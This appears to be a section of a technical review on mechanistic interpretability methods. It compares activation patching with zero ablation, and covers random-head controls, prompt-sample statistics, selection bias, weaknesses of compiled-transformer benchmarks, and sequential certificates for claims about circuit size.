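Restoring components in a corrupted run and ablating them in a normal one can have effects of different sizes, though the two are sometimes treated as estimates of the same importance. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* compares them for IOI in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an openly released model. For each of five pairs of names, a greedy search over 364 heads and MLPs chose six components whose restoration best recovered the score. The same six were then set to zero on the original prompt. The two effects differed in all five cases, by 0.224 to 0.852 on a scale where 1 is full recovery.

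| Names | Recovery from restoring six components | Gap between restoring and ablating | Difference between the two prompts that survives ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John | 1.000 | 0.678 | 24.5% |
| Alice, Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 | 22.4% |
| Sarah, Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 | 16.8% |
| Anna, Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 | 76.1% |
| Lucy, Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 | 39.6% |

Even a perfectly additive network would show such gaps. Suppose a head adds 5 to the score on the original prompt and 3 on the corrupted one. Restoring its original value in the corrupted run raises the score by 2, while zeroing it in the original run lowers the score by 5. Patching measures how much a component's contribution differs between two prompts, and zero ablation measures the whole contribution on one of them. The experiment changed both the prompt and the replacement value, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the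 gaps. Researchers can avoid this by using one kind of intervention in all four runs and changing only one choice when they check the result.

The result for Anna and Mike may be a sign of redundancy. Restoring the six components recovers the whole score, but zeroing them leaves 76% of the difference between the two prompts, as expected if another route also carried that difference. However, the measure does not show which prompt has the higher score, so the ablation could have reversed the preference instead. Searching again with the six components removed would help to distinguish these explanations.

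### Random controls

Researchers can test for general breakage by ablating an equal number of random heads in the same layers. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) did this in a 51-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with an added task of recalling a code word from earlier in the text. The selected heads were four of the 16 in the first layer.

| Ablated heads | Accuracy on code words | Loss on ordinary text |
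|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.706 |
| One selected head | 59.6–83.1% | 1.712–1.740 |
| All four selected heads | 15.1% | 1.823 |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 84.7% | 1.802 |

The four single ablations lowered accuracy by a total of 36.6 percentage points, but the joint ablation lowered it by 69.2. The excess of 32.6 points is the sum of all the interactions among the four heads. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because ablating the four other heads harmed performance on ordinary text almost as much but did not harm performance on the task. The heads may still not be substitutes for one another. Accuracy measures only whether the right word ranks first, so independent losses can leave it unchanged until they add up. Repeating the test with logits would show how much of the excess comes from using accuracy as the measure.

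A single random set can also be very unrepresentative. Xu tested Pythia 1B on sequences of random tokens in which one token occurs a second time and the model should repeat whatever followed it the first time. The intact model succeeded 4% of the time. Ablating one random set of heads, with the same number in each layer as the heads under study, raised this to 36%. Eight further sets averaged 8% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%. Someone who tested only the first set would have concluded that removing random heads improves performance ninefold. Xu looked for a cause and found none. In OLMo 1B, an open model of similar size, all eight sets scored between 0.75% and 1.95%, close to the intact model's 1%, so a single set would have been adequate there.

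Xu recommends using at least five random sets when the control has a large effect or one in an unexpected direction. Five sets can show that the control's effect varies widely, but they can't provide strong evidence that the selected heads matter more than random ones. Even if the selected heads were no different from random ones, they would do more damage than all five random sets one time in six. With nineteen random sets, that chance falls to one in twenty.

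To check an interaction, researchers should keep A, replace B with random heads from B's layers, and recalculate the interaction for each replacement. A control that only ablates random heads tests the size of the joint damage, not its excess over the damage from ablating A and B separately. *Conditional Co-Ablation* used a stricter version of the full comparison, with wrong starting sets matched for damage as well as depth.

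### Samples of prompts and the largest of many results

An interaction is an average over prompts, and its standard error is s/√n, where n is the number of prompts and s is the standard deviation of the interaction across prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues estimated the interaction between MLP1 and MLP3 as −0.039, with a 95% margin of ±0.011 from 1,000 prompt pairs. With 50 pairs the margin would be about ±0.049, too wide to distinguish the result from zero.

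All four runs should use the same prompts, so that differences between easy and hard prompts cancel. If each run used its own 1,000 prompts, and scores varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, the margin would be about ±0.25, more than twenty times as wide.

The recovered graph varies too. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* treats a circuit as a statistical estimate, which can change with the sample of prompts as well as with their wording. A direct check is to rerun the search on many random subsets of the prompts and count how often each edge appears. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn these counts into a guarantee. Each rerun drops every prompt with probability p. A component is in the circuit if more than a share τ of the reruns select it, and out if more than that share omit it. Otherwise the method abstains. With a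 chosen level of confidence, the decisions it does make stay the same after any

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

additions, deletions or replacements of prompts, where the brackets mean rounding down. If p is 0.9 and τ is 0.95, r is 5. On language tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer edges with equal or better accuracy.

Requiring this kind of stability can exclude redundant routes from the circuit. If a search keeps one branch of an OR gate on half of the subsets and the other branch on the rest, each branch gets about 50% of the votes. The method abstains on both, and the final circuit contains neither. Among the abstentions, two edges that each appear in about half of the reruns, but rarely together, are therefore good candidates for a joint ablation.

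Searching many combinations creates another bias, because chance has usually inflated the largest estimate. If none of GPT-2 small's 10,296 pairs of heads interacted and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest estimate would typically still be nearly four standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 0.02, that is almost 0.08, close to the interaction of 0.097 between backup head 10.6 and the name-movers. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the pair on one set of prompts and measuring its interaction on another.

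He and colleagues show that testing on fresh prompts reduces support for false claims about circuit size. From the Pythia-160m runs whose circuit sizes they compared, they collected 855 claims that a set of a given size could carry the answer. Each claim was false for every set their search had proposed. The search's own estimates, from the 256 prompt pairs it had used to choose the sets, supported 151 of these claims (18%). Estimates from only 100 newly sampled pairs supported them 12% of the time.

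### Benchmarks with nothing to find

A circuit-finding method can do well on transformers compiled from short programs even if it cannot find redundancy, because most of these programs contain no interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found interactions in only 30 of 129 programs, and even in those 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

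Interactions are rare because the compiler, Tracr, gives each variable of the program its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Changing one component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of these operations also uses something else that the corrupted input changes, for example when it compares two counts. Otherwise the effects add up. An OR gate whose two inputs both change with the prompt would normally appear as an interaction with the bypass, so most of these programs contain no such gate that a method could miss.

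Some tests on real models have the same weakness. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the two prompts differ by one word, noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically (correlation 0.996). The correlation was 0.509 on IOI with three unrelated names, and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A benchmark for redundancy needs a task and a pair of prompts that produce interactions.

### The cost of establishing a claim

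He and colleagues treat the number of interventions as something researchers can calculate before an experiment. They study claims such as "some set of at most two heads carries the answer", judged by their interchange test with a threshold such as 90%. A certificate is a rule for deciding when the evidence is strong enough to assert the claim. Researchers keep drawing new prompts and intervening until a weighted average over all possible success rates explains the data at least 1/α times better (20 times if α is 0.05) than the best explanation on which the claim is false. They can check after every intervention and stop at any time, and the chance of ever asserting a false claim stays at or below α.

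The cost depends on how easily data can distinguish the actual network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. He and colleagues call this quantity D*. It is the average evidence gained per intervention, measured as a KL divergence, when the researcher chooses interventions as well as possible. A certificate that is sure to assert a true claim needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D*

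interventions, using the natural logarithm. If D* is zero, no amount of data is enough.

For a set of heads with a true success rate μ and a threshold τ, D* compares two biased coins:

D* = μ · log(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) · log((1 − μ)/(1 − τ)) ≈ (μ − τ)² / (2τ(1 − τ))

The table applies the exact formula with a threshold of 90% and α = 0.05.

| True success rate | Gap to the threshold | Minimum average number of interventions |
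|---|---|---|
| 94% | 4 points | 290 |
| 92% | 2 points | 1,260 |
| 91% | 1 point | 5,230 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many interventions, because the random error of an estimate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The number of interventions needed has little to do with how large the difference sounds in the final report. For example, whether a circuit has two heads or three may depend on whether one pair succeeds on 90.1% or 89.9% of prompts.

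Ordinary estimates are unreliable close to the threshold. With 100 prompts and a success rate near 90%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. Of the 855 false claims, 179 were false by at most two points, and estimates from 100 prompts wrongly supported these 38% of the time. Estimates from 2,000 prompts still did so 15% of the time. In 171,000 simulated audits covering all 855 claims, the certificate wrongly supported a claim 163 times, or 0.1%.

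Showing that some set of k heads suffices takes far fewer interventions than showing that no smaller set does. The first claim needs only one successful set. A search can propose candidate sets by any method, as long as only interventions made after a set is proposed count as evidence for it, and the number of interventions depends on how early the search proposes a set that works. The second claim requires evidence against every smaller set. For one model, ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. There were between 56,280 and 165,600 pairs, and most clearly failed, so each pair needed only about two interventions on average.

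He and colleagues tested the method on seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, naming a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. Before the first test intervention, they recorded each claim, the candidate sets and the expected number of interventions. They certified 220 of 223 claims that a set of a given size suffices, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and 89% of these counts fell within the predicted range. The three claims without a certificate may still be true. Certification took about 340,000 interventions in total, compared with 8 million for finding the candidates. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two kinds of claim together determined the exact size of the smallest set. For naming capitals, for instance, this was two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and three in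 both the smaller and the larger Qwen2.5 model.

### What a certificate leaves open about backups

A certificate has the same limits as the interchange test. The size of the smallest set does not show how many sets of that size exist, and the test does not activate a backup that responds to a missing signal. The guarantee also covers only prompts drawn from the same source, so a route that the network never uses on those prompts goes undetected however small α is.

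The same method could directly test a claim about redundancy, such as the claim that the model fails on more than 90% of prompts when A and B are both ablated, but on fewer than 10% when either is ablated alone. This claim combines three success rates, each of which researchers could certify from yes-or-no outcomes. Once someone has found a good candidate pair, the test should take only a modest amount of computation unless one of the rates is close to its threshold. Testing the claim that a route has no backup takes far more computation, because the claim covers every set of components that might take over. Ruling out all sets of three heads in GPT-2 small would mean gathering evidence on 487,344 sets, and there could still be a backup spread over four heads.
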